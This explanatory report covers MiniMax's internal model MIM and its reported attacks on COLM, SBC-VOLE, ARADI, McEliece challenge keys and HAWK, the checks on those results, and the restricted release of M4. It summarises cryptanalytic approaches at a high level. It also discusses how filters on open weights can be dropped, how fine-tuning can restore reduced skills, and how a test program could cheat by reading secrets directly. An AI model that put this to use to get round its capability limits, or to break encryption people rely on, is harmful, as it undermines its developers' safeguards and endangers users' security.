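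The press reported five results in some detail. The main accounts are those by Leiphone and Faisal, and *又一国产模型官宣，AI开始走进科学发现的核心地带* (2026), from the Chinese news portal iFeng (凤凰网).

| Target | Type | Reported result | What the accounts credit to MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLM | authenticated encryption | forgery after two encryption queries | a new flaw in the design |
| SBC-VOLE | signature scheme | recovery of the private key | a new flaw in the design |
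| ARADI | block cipher | practical attacks on up to eight rounds, theoretical ones on nine to 12 | a new pattern in the design |
| TII McEliece | challenge keys | 94 private keys, 55 of them without earlier published solutions | better mathematics for a known approach, and faster code |
| HAWK | signature scheme | private key in 30 minutes on one core | an improvement on Anthropic's attack |

### New flaws in COLM and SBC-VOLE

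COLM is one of the winners of CAESAR, an international competition for authenticated encryption that ended in 2019. 凤凰网 reports that MIM found a flaw in COLM's structure and built a forgery that needs only two encryption queries, so the attacker first gets the key holder to encrypt two messages.

The attack on COLM needs only two queries, whereas Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES needs about $2^{105}$ chosen messages. Faster code could hardly explain so low a number, because it would reduce the program's running time, not the data the attacker has to collect. If the result holds up, COLM had a structural weakness that years of public review missed, which makes it probably the strongest sign of an original idea among the five. Knowing how close earlier attacks on COLM had come would settle the matter, but neither 凤凰网 nor Faisal discusses that. COLM uses AES as a component, but a flaw in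 the way COLM combines encrypted blocks does not weaken AES itself.

SBC-VOLE, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, is a much newer design. According to Faisal, its designers presented it at ASIACRYPT 2025, a leading cryptography conference, in December of that year, less than a year before MiniMax published. 凤凰网 reports that the flaw is in the mechanism that shortens the signatures, and that MIM recovered the private key for six parameter sets and two versions of the code. This is worse than forging one signature, because anyone with the key can sign anything.

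The breadth of the result suggests a design flaw, because a typing error like the one in DRS would normally affect only one program, though two versions can share a mistake if one grew out of the other. Signatures that resist quantum computers tend to be large, so designers are under pressure to shrink them, and each trick for doing so adds something that the security argument has to cover. An experienced cryptographer might well start by examining the size reduction, and so might a model that had read enough of the literature. The accounts credit MIM with finding the problem but do not report whether anyone had pointed it towards that part of the scheme. They also omit the attack's running time and the number of signatures the attacker must collect.

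Based on the available accounts, both results therefore count as new ideas. The COLM result is more surprising, because COLM had won a competition and remained unbroken for years afterwards, while SBC-VOLE had passed only conference review.

### ARADI

The full version of ARADI, the National Security Agency's 2024 block cipher, has 16 rounds. Leiphone reports that researchers had previously reached only five rounds and that MIM reached eight, recovering the complete master key in as little as 2.4 seconds on one core. It also reports that MIM set new theoretical records on nine to 12 rounds.

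The figure of five presumably refers to practical attacks. If MIM set new records on nine or more rounds, earlier records must have existed for at least some of those versions, so theoretical attacks had already gone well beyond five rounds. ARADI is very likely the unnamed "recent block cipher" in MiniMax's summary. The practical advance is then three rounds. The theoretical advance is hard to measure, because Leiphone gives neither the earlier maximum nor the complexity of the new attacks.

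Attacks become much harder between eight rounds and nine, much as they do for AES between six and seven. The full cipher has four more rounds than the longest version MIM attacked, even in theory.

Leiphone credits MIM with noticing a mathematical pattern in ARADI's published parameters that nobody had seen before. That would be a new idea, though perhaps a more limited one than finding a flaw in COLM. Attacks on block ciphers mostly combine a standard technique with a newly found property of the cipher, and the article does not name the technique. A senior cryptographer told Leiphone that the designers had never published their criteria for choosing the parameters, so it was too early to judge whether ARADI was completely broken. The missing criteria may also help explain why the pattern went unnoticed for two years, since outsiders had to work out for themselves which of the cipher's features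 were deliberate.

### The McEliece challenge

MiniMax's most widely reported number, a speed-up of up to 43,400-fold, comes from a problem that others had already opened up. Robert McEliece proposed his encryption scheme in 1978. The public key describes an error-correcting code that looks random. The private key is the code's hidden algebraic structure, which lets the owner correct errors quickly and so decrypt messages. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, runs the challenge.

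TechNode reports that MiniMax recovered 94 private keys, including 55 with no previously published solution. 凤凰网 reports that, on challenges with an existing record, MIM's program took between 1.80 and 5.36 seconds on a 64-core server.

Five months earlier, *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues, 2026) had described a new algebraic way to recover such keys. The researchers tried it on TII challenges supposed to offer between 83 and 248 bits of security, some of which an earlier paper had studied. They also recovered a key for CFS, a related signature scheme, in 14 hours with 24 GB of memory, which many desktop computers have. Their attack does not break the parameters of Classic McEliece, the version submitted to NIST.

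A label of 248 bits records how hard a key should have been under the attacks the organisers had in mind. Once a better attack exists, the label no longer measures the difficulty, and anyone with a good enough program may be able to solve a key with a high label. One efficient solver can also work through a whole series of keys without a new idea for each. The 55 new solutions are therefore good evidence that MIM's solver is efficient, but they are not 55 separate discoveries.

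No press account connects MIM's method with the one Briaud and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether the model started from their paper. Leiphone does count McEliece among the problems people already knew how to attack, and says MIM greatly sped up the existing methods.

It also gives some idea of where the speed came from. MIM is supposed to have found a hidden mathematical property that shrinks the system of equations by a factor of up to 6.59, and then to have tuned the code closely to modern processors. Suppose that the factor applies to the number of equations and the number of unknowns alike, and that the solver uses ordinary elimination, where the work grows with the cube of the size. The algebra would then save a factor of

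$$6.59^3\approx 286.$$

The previous best time was 9.2 hours, about 6,180 times as long as 5.36 seconds, the slower end of MIM's range. After the algebraic savings, that leaves a factor of roughly 20 for the code and the hardware. If the solver's work grows only with the square of the size, the algebra would save a factor of about 43 and leave more than 140. These are rough estimates, and the reported reduction is a maximum that may not apply to the same keys. Still, they suggest that MIM likely improved both the mathematics and the code, as MiniMax says, and that neither improvement would have been enough alone.

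The accounts disagree about whose record MIM beat. Faisal attributes the 9.2 hours to a cluster of graphics processors at Anthropic, while Leiphone attributes them to a paper at a leading cryptography conference. 凤凰网 mentions both earlier public records and Anthropic's cluster, so MiniMax may have compared its solver with both. Anthropic's July post is not the source, because it covers only the HAWK and AES projects. MIM improved on human work if the record came from a paper by academic cryptographers, but may have improved on another model's work if it came from Anthropic. Either way, the 9.2 hours are an earlier solver's time, so somebody had already solved at least one such key.

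### HAWK

HAWK is the clearest case of building on others' work. The Hacker News noted that Anthropic's July release included a technical paper and working code for recovering HAWK-256 keys. MiniMax or MIM could therefore start with that code and try to make it faster. According to 凤凰网, MIM did build on Anthropic's research and optimised the algorithm further.

Anthropic's program needs about three hours and 42 minutes on 96 cores. Faisal reports that MIM recovered an equivalent private key in 30 minutes on a single core. Multiplying hours by cores gives

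$$3.7\times 96\approx 355$$

core-hours for Anthropic's version and half a core-hour for MIM's, a reduction of about 710 times. The comparison is rough. Processors differ, and a job spread over 96 cores usually wastes some of their capacity. Anthropic also needed its program mainly to show that the attack works and may not have tried very hard to make it fast.

A factor of 710 is large for code tuning alone, and 凤凰网's wording suggests changes to the algorithm as well. No account gives the share of the speedup due to each. Results for a larger version of HAWK would help, but the press has reported none. MIM's time presumably also refers to HAWK-256, since Anthropic had a running time to beat for that size. If the same factor carried over to HAWK-512, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key would drop from $2^{108}$ to between $2^{98}$ and $2^{99}$, which is still far too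 many to run.

Speeding up a working attack also differs from finding a new one because the model can measure its progress after every change. When it searches for a new flaw, it may work for days with no indication of whether one exists, which was the problem with AES in July. If someone had given MIM Anthropic's paper, it began its work on HAWK with evidence that an attack existed.

### What "primarily" covers

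TechNode reports that MiniMax, in a general statement, said the findings "primarily originated" from the model and the research team organised and verified them. TechNode is more cautious in its opening sentence, writing that the model "helped discover" the attacks.

MiniMax may use "primarily" to mean that MIM produced most of the findings alone and people produced a few. In that case, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model or a researcher discovered the flaw in COLM. It may instead mean that people contributed to every finding and MIM did most of the work each time, in which case no single result would show what the model can do unaided. A statement about each attack would resolve the ambiguity, but the press accounts relay only the general statement.

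The team evidently decided to go beyond the benchmark, but MiniMax has not disclosed who chose these five targets. A model might have picked COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI by reading several years of conference papers and ranking the designs by how fragile they looked. HAWK and McEliece look more like choices made by people. Both had been the subject of new attacks that summer, and a company that wants to show off a model has an obvious reason to try to beat a rival's published time.

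MiniMax also hasn't disclosed how much its researchers steered the model. As with Anthropic's short prompts on AES, the content of any messages would matter more than their number. If a researcher suggested looking at how SBC-VOLE shortens its signatures, a large part of the discovery was the researcher's.

A long search produces many ideas that fail and some that only seem to fail, and a person or a model has to decide which to drop. In Anthropic's HAWK project, copies of the model made some of these decisions. If people made them at MiniMax, their judgement would not be visible in the finished program. MiniMax's phrase "automated cryptanalysis" does not rule out a good deal of such help.

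"Organised" presumably includes selecting the results and arranging them into the eight reports that MiniMax released. The press accounts do not mention whether MIM or the team drafted them. Whoever drafts a report decides how to describe the way the result was reached and how much credit to give earlier work, though this does not affect whether an attack works.

This matters most for COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI, where the achievement was noticing something others had missed, and a single hint could have given it away. The starting point for HAWK was public, as was at least one promising approach to McEliece, so a researcher who told MIM where to begin on those two would have passed on little that the model could not have found in the literature. It remains an open question who did the optimising on those two, though MiniMax credits MIM.

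## How the findings were checked

Anyone with a computer can run most of MiniMax's attacks, but outsiders have publicly checked only one part of the release, the McEliece challenge. For the rest, the public evidence is MiniMax's published code and the company's statement that its researchers verified the findings.

A cryptographer who had worked on network security for the Beijing Olympics told Leiphone what a sound result requires. The researchers have to state the rules, including how much data the attacker sees and how many queries are allowed. They have to turn the idea into a derivation and a working algorithm, and produce something verifiable, such as a key. They have to report how much time, memory, data and computing power the attack needs. The attack also has to work repeatedly in an ordinary environment and pass third-party review. MiniMax can meet most of these requirements by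 itself, but not the third-party review.

### Results that prove themselves

A collision in a hash function is the easiest result to check. The checker runs both messages through the function's official program and compares the resulting fingerprints. Two different messages have the same 256-bit fingerprint by chance only about once in $2^{256}$ tries, or roughly $10^{77}$, so one matching pair is enough to confirm the result.

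Checking Blender takes more care because its official program contains bugs that earlier models had already exploited, so a pair that matches there might only demonstrate a bug. The checker needs a corrected program and has to compare the correction with the designers' specification. MIM patched the code for LOCKER and ROLLO-I before attacking the mathematics, and those patches need the same comparison to confirm that they did not weaken the schemes.

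A checker can test a recovered HAWK key by signing a new message and seeing whether the official program accepts the signature, and a recovered ROLLO-I key by using it to unlock a new exchange. The forgery against COLM works if the official decryption program accepts a message that the key holder never encrypted. An attack on keys might work for only a few of them, so the checker should generate many fresh keys, give the attack program only the public halves, and count how often it succeeds. MiniMax's summary gives running times but no success rates.

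The McEliece challenge is a better test because its organiser, TII, made the keys years ago without MiniMax's involvement. TII also supplies a checking program. A correct private key generates the public key that TII published.

Finding such a key can take much longer than checking it. Chai and Fan (2026) report in *Packing Stern into L2* that finding one of the challenge keys took about 21 hours on ten graphics processors (GPUs). TII's program confirmed the answer in 6.12 seconds.

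### MiniMax's own verification

TechNode gives no details of how the research team verified the findings. MiniMax has not disclosed how many people took part, whether any of them were cryptographers, or how long the checks took. It is also unclear whether they only reran MIM's programs or wrote their own.

Rerunning a program leaves several things unchecked, including whether the attack uses only information that a real attacker would have. A program on the same machine as the scheme could read the secret directly and still print the correct key. CryptanalysisBench keeps the secrets in a separate environment for this reason. MiniMax says it used the benchmark's setup for Tier 2, but it has not disclosed what separation it used for the other targets.

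Running the code also can't show that a result is new. That requires a literature search, and MiniMax was not always careful about this in its summary. It left out the 2009 attack on Blender and claimed a record number of attacked rounds for a cipher that is very likely ARADI. Cryptographers had already published theoretical attacks on 12 rounds of ARADI in 2025, and MIM did not attack more rounds than that, so the claim holds only for practical attacks.

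The published code shows more clearly than the press accounts do that MiniMax's McEliece work drew on earlier research. Chai and Fan write that MiniMax used one main method alongside an auxiliary one called HOVER. Saarinen had published that method in August in *HOVER* (2026), along with the keys he recovered, and credited a large language model with discovering its main shortcut. So at least part of MiniMax's McEliece work started from a published method that another model had helped to find. Chai and Fan do not say how many of the 94 keys came from each method.

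### The code release and the notice to designers

The McEliece code that MiniMax released with its reports carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify and republish it. Outsiders can therefore repeat MiniMax's run, change the program, try it on other keys and publish the results.

The release also contains costs that the press left out. As Chai and Fan report from it, MiniMax needed 66,722 core-hours for the challenge TII-250, meaning that one processor core would have needed 66,722 hours. MiniMax spread the work over 5,120 to 10,240 cores. On the 64-core server that solved other challenges in seconds, it would have taken

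$$\frac{66{,}722}{64\times 24}\approx 43\text{ days}.$$

Faisal reports that MiniMax notified the designers of the affected schemes before publishing. The dates, the recipients and their replies have not been disclosed. Advance notice gives designers, who are well placed to find a mistake, a chance to do so. In July, advance notice also led HAWK's designers to publicly confirm Anthropic's finding.

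A similar statement from the designers of COLM or SBC-VOLE would be strong evidence, particularly on whether the flaw lies in the design or only in a program. Neither such a statement nor a public objection was known by early December 2026. The lack of response is hard to interpret for the old competition entries, since their designers may have moved on to other work long ago and have little reason to defend a scheme that nobody uses.

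### Outside reproduction

Faisal wrote on 23 November that nobody had yet established an independent reproduction. A paper by Chai and Fan of MachineFi Labs is dated the same day. They rewrote the slowest part of MiniMax's McEliece program for GPUs and kept the algebra that turns its output into a key.

They first solved two challenges that MiniMax had already solved, TII-245 and TII-228. They then solved three more for which they knew of no documented solution.

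| Challenge | MiniMax's reported run | Chai and Fan's run |
|---|---|---|
| TII-245 | 42 minutes on 64 cores | 20 minutes on one GPU |
| TII-228 | 57 minutes on 2,048 to 5,120 cores | 19 minutes on eight GPUs |
| TII-237 | none reported | about 22 GPU-hours |
| TII-235 | none reported | 4.3 hours on ten GPUs |
| TII-185 | none reported | about 21 hours on ten GPUs |

The number in each name is the organisers' 2023 estimate of the key's security in bits, but TII-185 took the most computation of the five.

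All five keys passed TII's checker and a second program that Chai and Fan wrote. They published the keys, so readers can repeat the check without repeating the search. The computing cost about $4.30 for TII-228 and $79 for TII-235.

The reproduction was only partly independent, because most of the method and some of the code came from MiniMax. This matters less than it would in most sciences, since a mistake in MiniMax's algebra could make the search fail but could not make a wrong key pass TII's test. The three additional keys also show that the method works beyond the cases MiniMax chose to report.

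Chai and Fan re-solved only two of MiniMax's 94 keys. They did not test the runs that took a few seconds, and they quote MiniMax's running times without measuring them again. Their paper does not address Waterfall, Blender, LOCKER, ROLLO-I, COLM, SBC-VOLE, ARADI or HAWK, and no outside reproduction of those findings was known by early December. The collisions in Waterfall and Blender would be the quickest to confirm, and some readers of the code have presumably tried, but nobody is known to have published the results.

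### Attacks that nobody can run

MIM's theoretical attacks on nine to 12 rounds of ARADI need a different kind of check because each rests on an argument that the attack would work and an estimate of its complexity. MiniMax writes that derivations and complexity estimates "aren't enough", and by that standard these attacks are the weakest of the results.

A reviewer has to follow the argument, recount the operations and test any parts small enough to run. Anthropic's researchers spent nearly a month doing this for seven-round AES in July.

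A theoretical attack may contain an error that no failed run would expose. Suppose it relies on a pattern thought to occur once in $2^{80}$ messages, but the pattern actually occurs once in $2^{90}$. The attack would then need about a thousand times as much data as its author believed. If the attack were practical, the error would soon become obvious because the program would keep running without finding the key. In a theoretical attack, the wrong figure could stay in the literature until somebody redid the calculation.

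MIM's practical attack on eight rounds gives some support to the theoretical attacks on more rounds, if they all use the same pattern in the cipher. The program would be unlikely to recover the master key if the pattern were not there. But the practical attack does not test the additional rounds that the theoretical attacks cover. No review of these attacks by outside cryptographers was known by early December.

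TII also judged theory and practice differently in the McEliece challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Its judges chose the best submission for the theoretical key recovery prize, while the practical prizes went to the researchers who solved the hardest instances.

An attack can succeed on small keys while the estimate of how much computation it needs for large ones remains unproven. Briaud and colleagues recovered several challenge keys with their method, but they only conjecture how the computation grows with key size. Two days after submitting the paper, they removed the sentence "This breaks the scheme" from the abstract to avoid misunderstanding. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind post-quantum cryptography, also separates these two kinds of evidence. It lists the TII recoveries as demonstrations on particular small keys and notes that nobody has run a key recovery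 at a Classic McEliece size. For one conjectured attack, a single step would take about $2^{454}$ operations at the lowest security level.

MiniMax's results do not close that gap. The number of check equations in a McEliece public key is one measure of the key's size. The largest key that Chai and Fan solved has 153, while the smallest in Classic McEliece has 768. Chai and Fan state that their experiments do not show practical key recovery at Classic McEliece sizes.

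### Where the factor of 43,400 comes from

The most widely repeated figure in the coverage doesn't follow from the times printed beside it. Leiphone reports that MIM cut a record of 9.2 hours to 1.8 seconds, a speed-up of 43,400 times. But 9.2 hours is 33,120 seconds, and

$$\frac{33{,}120}{1.8}=18{,}400.$$

凤凰网 gives ranges instead: running times of 1.80 to 5.36 seconds and speed-ups of 6,180 to 43,400 times. Dividing by the slower time gives

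$$\frac{33{,}120}{5.36}\approx 6{,}180,$$

which is exactly the lower end of the range. The 9.2-hour record therefore almost certainly belongs to the challenge that MIM's program solved in 5.36 seconds.

The factor of 43,400 must then come from a different challenge, with a longer previous time. If MIM's program solved that one in 1.80 seconds, the earlier solver needed

$$43{,}400\times 1.80=78{,}120\text{ seconds},$$

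or 21.7 hours. If the factor belongs to one of the slower runs, the earlier time was longer still, up to about 65 hours. The press accounts name no such baseline. Leiphone probably combined the best-known old record with the fastest new time and the largest ratio, although the three do not belong together.

The press accounts also differ on whether the 9.2-hour record came from Anthropic's GPU cluster or from a conference paper. If MiniMax used both as baselines, one could be the source of the 9.2 hours and the other of the longer time, and each newspaper may have reported only half of the comparison.

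The conference paper may be Bardet, Lemoine and Tillich's *An attack on the CFS scheme and on TII McEliece challenges* (2026), which appeared at CRYPTO. They recovered challenge keys with a claimed security of up to 210 bits. Their abstract gives no running time, but Chai and Fan say the work on the 210-bit key took minutes. If the 9.2-hour figure comes from the CRYPTO paper, it must refer to another key or an earlier run.

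The Anthropic cluster is harder to trace, and although the attribution to Anthropic may well be right, it rests on the press accounts alone. Chai and Fan cite a recent McEliece paper by S. A. Weis, apparently the Weis who co-wrote Anthropic's HAWK paper, but they list that computation under ordinary processors. The only earlier GPU result for which they give a computing time is by Saarinen, who works at Tampere University. Part of that calculation took 27.2 GPU-hours on eight processors.

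Whatever the baseline, the ratio compares two programs on different machines, for keys that somebody had already recovered. It can't be calculated for the 55 keys without a published solution, because there is no earlier time to divide by. Some of the keys MiniMax recovered also took far more computation than a reader would expect from the headline. If all 64 cores were busy for the full 5.36 seconds, that run used about 0.095 core-hours, and TII-250 took roughly 700,000 times as much.

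### Reposts and a lecture

Anthropic staff noticed the results quickly. Faisal names one of them as Levent Alpöge, who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day MiniMax's post appeared. 凤凰网 mentions a repost by a verified Anthropic engineer. Leiphone reports that Henry Yuen, a Columbia University professor who works on quantum cryptography, cited the results in a lecture as an example of current research.

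None of the accounts mentions Alpöge, the engineer or Yuen running an attack or checking a derivation. They are knowledgeable, and a competitor's staff have no obvious reason to advertise MiniMax's work, so their interest suggests that the results did not look absurd to them. But people can repost an announcement without opening the code, or cite a new result in a lecture after reading only the published report.

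The same caution applies to a senior cryptographer's comment to Leiphone that it was too early to call ARADI completely broken, because Leiphone does not name the person or say whether they had examined MIM's attack. Chai and Fan said less about the importance of MiniMax's work, but they published keys that anyone can test.

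## Where the internal model sits in MiniMax's model line

MiniMax launched M4, its largest released model, 13 days after the date on its cryptanalysis post, so MIM may have been M4 under another name. No known source explicitly identifies MIM as M4, though one second-hand report comes close.

### From M2.7 to M4

MiniMax's main text models belong to its M series, and the M2 and M3 models have open weights. The original M2's licence allowed commercial use, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

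MiniMax released M2.7 in March 2026 and used it in its own research. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka writes that a researcher defines an experiment, and the model then inspects training runs, reads the logs, works out why a measurement has changed, fixes code and adjusts settings. MiniMax estimates that this system handles 30 to 50 percent of its daily work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In a separate experiment, M2.7 spent 100 rounds revising an internal programming tool without human help, and results on MiniMax's own tests improved by 30 percent. Raschka notes that both figures are internal measurements and that outsiders lack the details to reproduce them.

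MiniMax's models were already doing research under human direction eight months before the MIM post. The cryptanalysis team may have worked the same way, with people defining a task and the model carrying it out, but MiniMax has not said whether it did.

M3 followed on 1 June. MiniMax presented it as an open-weight model but on the first day directed users to its own services. The weights were public by early July. M3.1 Flash, released in the autumn, was the newest text model on MiniMax's website when the company published MIM's results.

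MiniMax released M4 late in the evening of 3 December, Beijing time. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a review published at 23:43, describes the model as just released. Some accounts date the release to 4 December, when much of the press coverage appeared, including TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
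|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | March 2026 | about 230 billion | about 10 billion |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion |
| MIM | reported 20 November 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and M4 has more than six times as many as M3. These models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which keeps running costs down. The figures for M3 come from Hugging Face's *MiniMax M3 AWQ INT4*, a page for a compressed copy of the model.

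M4 was also much more capable than M3. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), reports scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. M4 scored 47 on the company's general index, up from 19 for M3. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 2 to 56 percent. On a scientific version of the test, it rose from under 1 percent to 43 percent.

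佘宗明 (2026), in *MiniMax不是慕容复*, quotes MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, telling business partners in early December that the earlier model, M3, had been done "very badly". Yan blamed this on having only one department work on language models, and said the whole company had worked on M4.

Cryptanalysis requires much the same skills as the terminal tests, since both involve writing, running and correcting programs. A model at M3's level would be unlikely to produce the attacks that MiniMax reported, so MIM was probably much closer in ability to M4 than to M3, whether or not MIM and M4 are related.

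### What MiniMax has disclosed about MIM

MiniMax calls MIM its "latest" internal model in the title of its post but gives few other details about it. The company introduces the name with "that we will call", which suggests that it coined the name for the post. The name would fit any of MiniMax's unreleased models, and the company could reuse it for a different one.

MiniMax has not disclosed the internal model's size, how it was trained, which model it was built on or what tools it used. Each of these affects how to interpret the results.

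The internal model's size would give some idea of how much computing power the research used, because a long search with a model as large as M4 takes far more than the same search with one as large as M2.7.

If MIM's training data extended into the autumn of 2026, it could have included the CryptanalysisBench paper, Anthropic's code for HAWK and Saarinen's method for the McEliece challenge. MiniMax may also have trained the model specifically on cryptographic problems. If so, the results would be weaker evidence about the company's general models.

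The base model matters for a similar reason. Developers often train an existing model further for a particular purpose, which costs much less than training a new one. MIM could be such an adaptation, or it could be a general model that happened to be good at cryptanalysis.

The tools could explain much of the success. A model that can use mathematical software and run many experiments at once has a large advantage over one working alone at a command line. MiniMax has not disclosed whether copies of MIM worked as a team, as Anthropic's model did on HAWK, or what software MIM ran with.

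CryptanalysisBench appeared on 20 July and Anthropic's HAWK attack on 28 July, so MIM presumably worked on both between then and 20 November. M3 was already public, and M4 must have been in development for at least part of that period.

### Is MIM a version of M4?

The most direct evidence connecting MIM to M4 is a reported remark by MiniMax's head of AI safety in an early December South China Morning Post article. According to *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), a summary of the article by the news site AIAIAI.FYI, the safety head said that "an M4 model" had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST. MiniMax had reported the same kind of result for MIM two weeks before M4's launch.

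The safety head may have been talking about MIM, which would make MIM a version of M4. MiniMax may instead have tested M4 separately on the NIST candidates while preparing the launch and obtained similar results, in which case two different models would have this ability. Or the newspaper or the summary may have treated two models as one, an easy mistake in a week when most coverage of MiniMax was about M4. The phrase is not enough to decide between these explanations, particularly since AIAIAI.FYI had only one source and labelled the story as unconfirmed.

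An earlier report, published by 凤凰网 on 23 November, cited an informed source who called MIM a wholly new model, not yet released and only for internal use. If that is right, MIM was not M3 or M3.1 Flash with some extra training. It could still have been M4, which on that date was also new, unreleased and available only inside the company, apart from any early testers.

SecurityLab's *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ* (2026), from a Russian security news site, reports that early versions of M4 helped refine the model, prepare its training data and optimise the computing systems. MiniMax was therefore using unfinished versions of M4 for technical work before the launch, which is some circumstantial evidence that its cryptanalysts could have used one too.

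MIM could also have been one of the specialist models behind M4. MiniMax says it trained separate models in 28 domains and then merged them into M4. A model trained for mathematics or security would have been a natural choice for cryptanalysis, and a specialist can be better in its own field than the merged model. No known source connects MIM with any of these specialists.

Limited compute is another reason to suspect that the internal model is related to M4. In its account of M4, MiniMax describes "persistent compute constraints" and says it repeatedly reached the limits of the power supply on several kinds of chip. Yan says the whole company was behind the project. A company in that position would have had little capacity to train a second, unrelated model of similar ability at the same time. It could more easily have adapted M4 or used an existing version. It could still have trained a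 smaller specialist model on a different base, though.

MiniMax also calls M4 "the most intelligent model we have ever trained". Taken literally, this rules out a separate MIM that is more intelligent overall. The MIM could still be part of M4's development, or a separate model that is weaker in general but stronger in cryptanalysis. Companies use such phrases loosely in announcements, so this is only weak evidence.

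The case for two separate models rests mostly on how people have written about them. *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site CoinLab, reported on 7 December that MIM was still internal, four days after M4 became available to paying customers. If so, MIM can't be the public version of M4. But MiniMax reduced the public version's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so there is also a fuller M4 that the public cannot use, and MIM could be that model or an earlier form of it. CoinLab cites MiniMax's November post and other news sites, and gives no sign of having asked the company how the models are related.

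MIM could also belong to a later project. IT之家 reports that on 5 December Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said M4.1 was in development and that the company had found a way to expand reinforcement learning further. A team working on that in November might have had an experimental model more capable than M4, but then it would be odd for MiniMax to call M4 its most intelligent model two weeks later.

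M4's scores against foreign models do little to settle the matter. *MiniMax M4 출시* (박정환, 2026), a Korean developer's summary of the technical report, lists M4 at 33.0 on the programming test FrontierCode-AA 2.0, against 48.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, M4 scored 44.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3. A model that far behind could still have improved on Anthropic's HAWK attack, which was already public and came from an older model. A model can also be better at algebra than at maintaining large programs.

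MIM seems somewhat more likely to be an early or specialised version of M4 than an unrelated model, mainly because the abilities, dates and limited computing power all fit. The evidence is too indirect for more confidence. MiniMax could settle the question by stating how the two models are related. Outsiders would find it harder, because the public M4 might fail on the same schemes only because of the restrictions MiniMax placed on it. An institution with the unrestricted version could learn more by running it on Waterfall or LOCKER under the benchmark's rules, though success would not prove that MIM was the same model.

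### Who can use MIM and M4

The public cannot download MIM or send it requests. CoinLab reports that qualified researchers can ask for access by email, but does not give the criteria or the number of people admitted. If MiniMax grants such requests, "internal-only" means that the company plans no public release, though some people outside it may still use the model.

| Version | Who can use it | Weights |
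|---|---|---|
| MIM | MiniMax's researchers; qualified outsiders may ask by email | none public |
| M4, public version | anyone with an account | promised, not yet published |
| M4, Cyber edition | approved security research institutions | none public |

The public version of M4 is available through MiniMax's API, the M Plan subscription and the MiniMax Code coding assistant. SecurityLab reports that M4 showed such dangerous cybersecurity skills in testing that MiniMax limited some of them before the launch. *MiniMax M4* (Dobler, 2026) also describes these limits. According to TrustList's software directory entry, also titled *MiniMax M4* and based on MiniMax's launch page, only approved institutions will get the Cyber edition.

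The Chinese company Moonshot had done something similar six weeks earlier. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro amid concern about increasingly autonomous hacking.

Price is one reason to limit a public model. Anthropic's model produced about a billion tokens while working on AES in July, at a cost of roughly $100,000. TrustList gives M4's price as $3.10 per million tokens of output. A billion tokens would therefore cost

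$$1{,}000\times \$3.10=\$3{,}100,$$

plus a charge for the text the model reads. M4 might need many more tokens for the same result, or might never reach it. But if the public version did have MIM's skills, many small groups could afford to search for new attacks.

A company can reduce a model's skill in an area by changing how it is trained or by putting a filter in front of it. With open weights, only the first method offers much protection, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the filter. Even then, users may restore some of the skill by training the model further. MiniMax also could not take back weights that people had copied, whereas it can close an account or change the rules of its own service at any time.

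These risks help explain why MiniMax did not release M4's weights with the model. TrustList reports that MiniMax wants to complete internal and third-party safety evaluations first, and hopes to do so within weeks. 爱范儿 also gave a timeline of a few weeks on the night of the launch. In the public repository, 박정환 found only a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, with no licence or date. IT之家 notes that Artificial Analysis currently lists M4 as a closed-weights model, although MiniMax markets it as open.

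MiniMax had not missed a public date for the release, although AIAIAI.FYI calls this a delay over concerns about encryption. M3's weights had apparently also come out some weeks after its launch. The bigger change is that the release now depends on a safety evaluation. MiniMax has not disclosed what result would stop the release, or whether the downloadable version will have the same reduced skills as the public one.

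In July, Ryan Lee said that MiniMax would keep releasing open weights. That same month, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought China might soon change its approach to open models, as the best of them caught up with the leading closed ones. MiniMax has not broken Lee's promise by holding back M4's weights for a few weeks. Keeping MIM private did not break it either, since a company can keep publishing open models without publishing every model it trains.

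The safety head seems to have been more cautious than Lee. The South China Morning Post apparently centered its December article on the safety head's view that restricted, closed-source AI may be needed because of the danger to encryption. If that view prevails at MiniMax, the company may give only selected researchers access to future models with MIM's skills, even if it keeps releasing the weights of other models.

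Restricted access also makes it harder to find out what such models can do to the encryption people rely on. *MiniMax攻破密码难题* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, cites experts who want leading laboratories to disclose whether they have tried their strongest models on deployed systems and what they found. MiniMax has not disclosed whether it tried MIM on any deployed systems beyond the ciphers in the benchmark.
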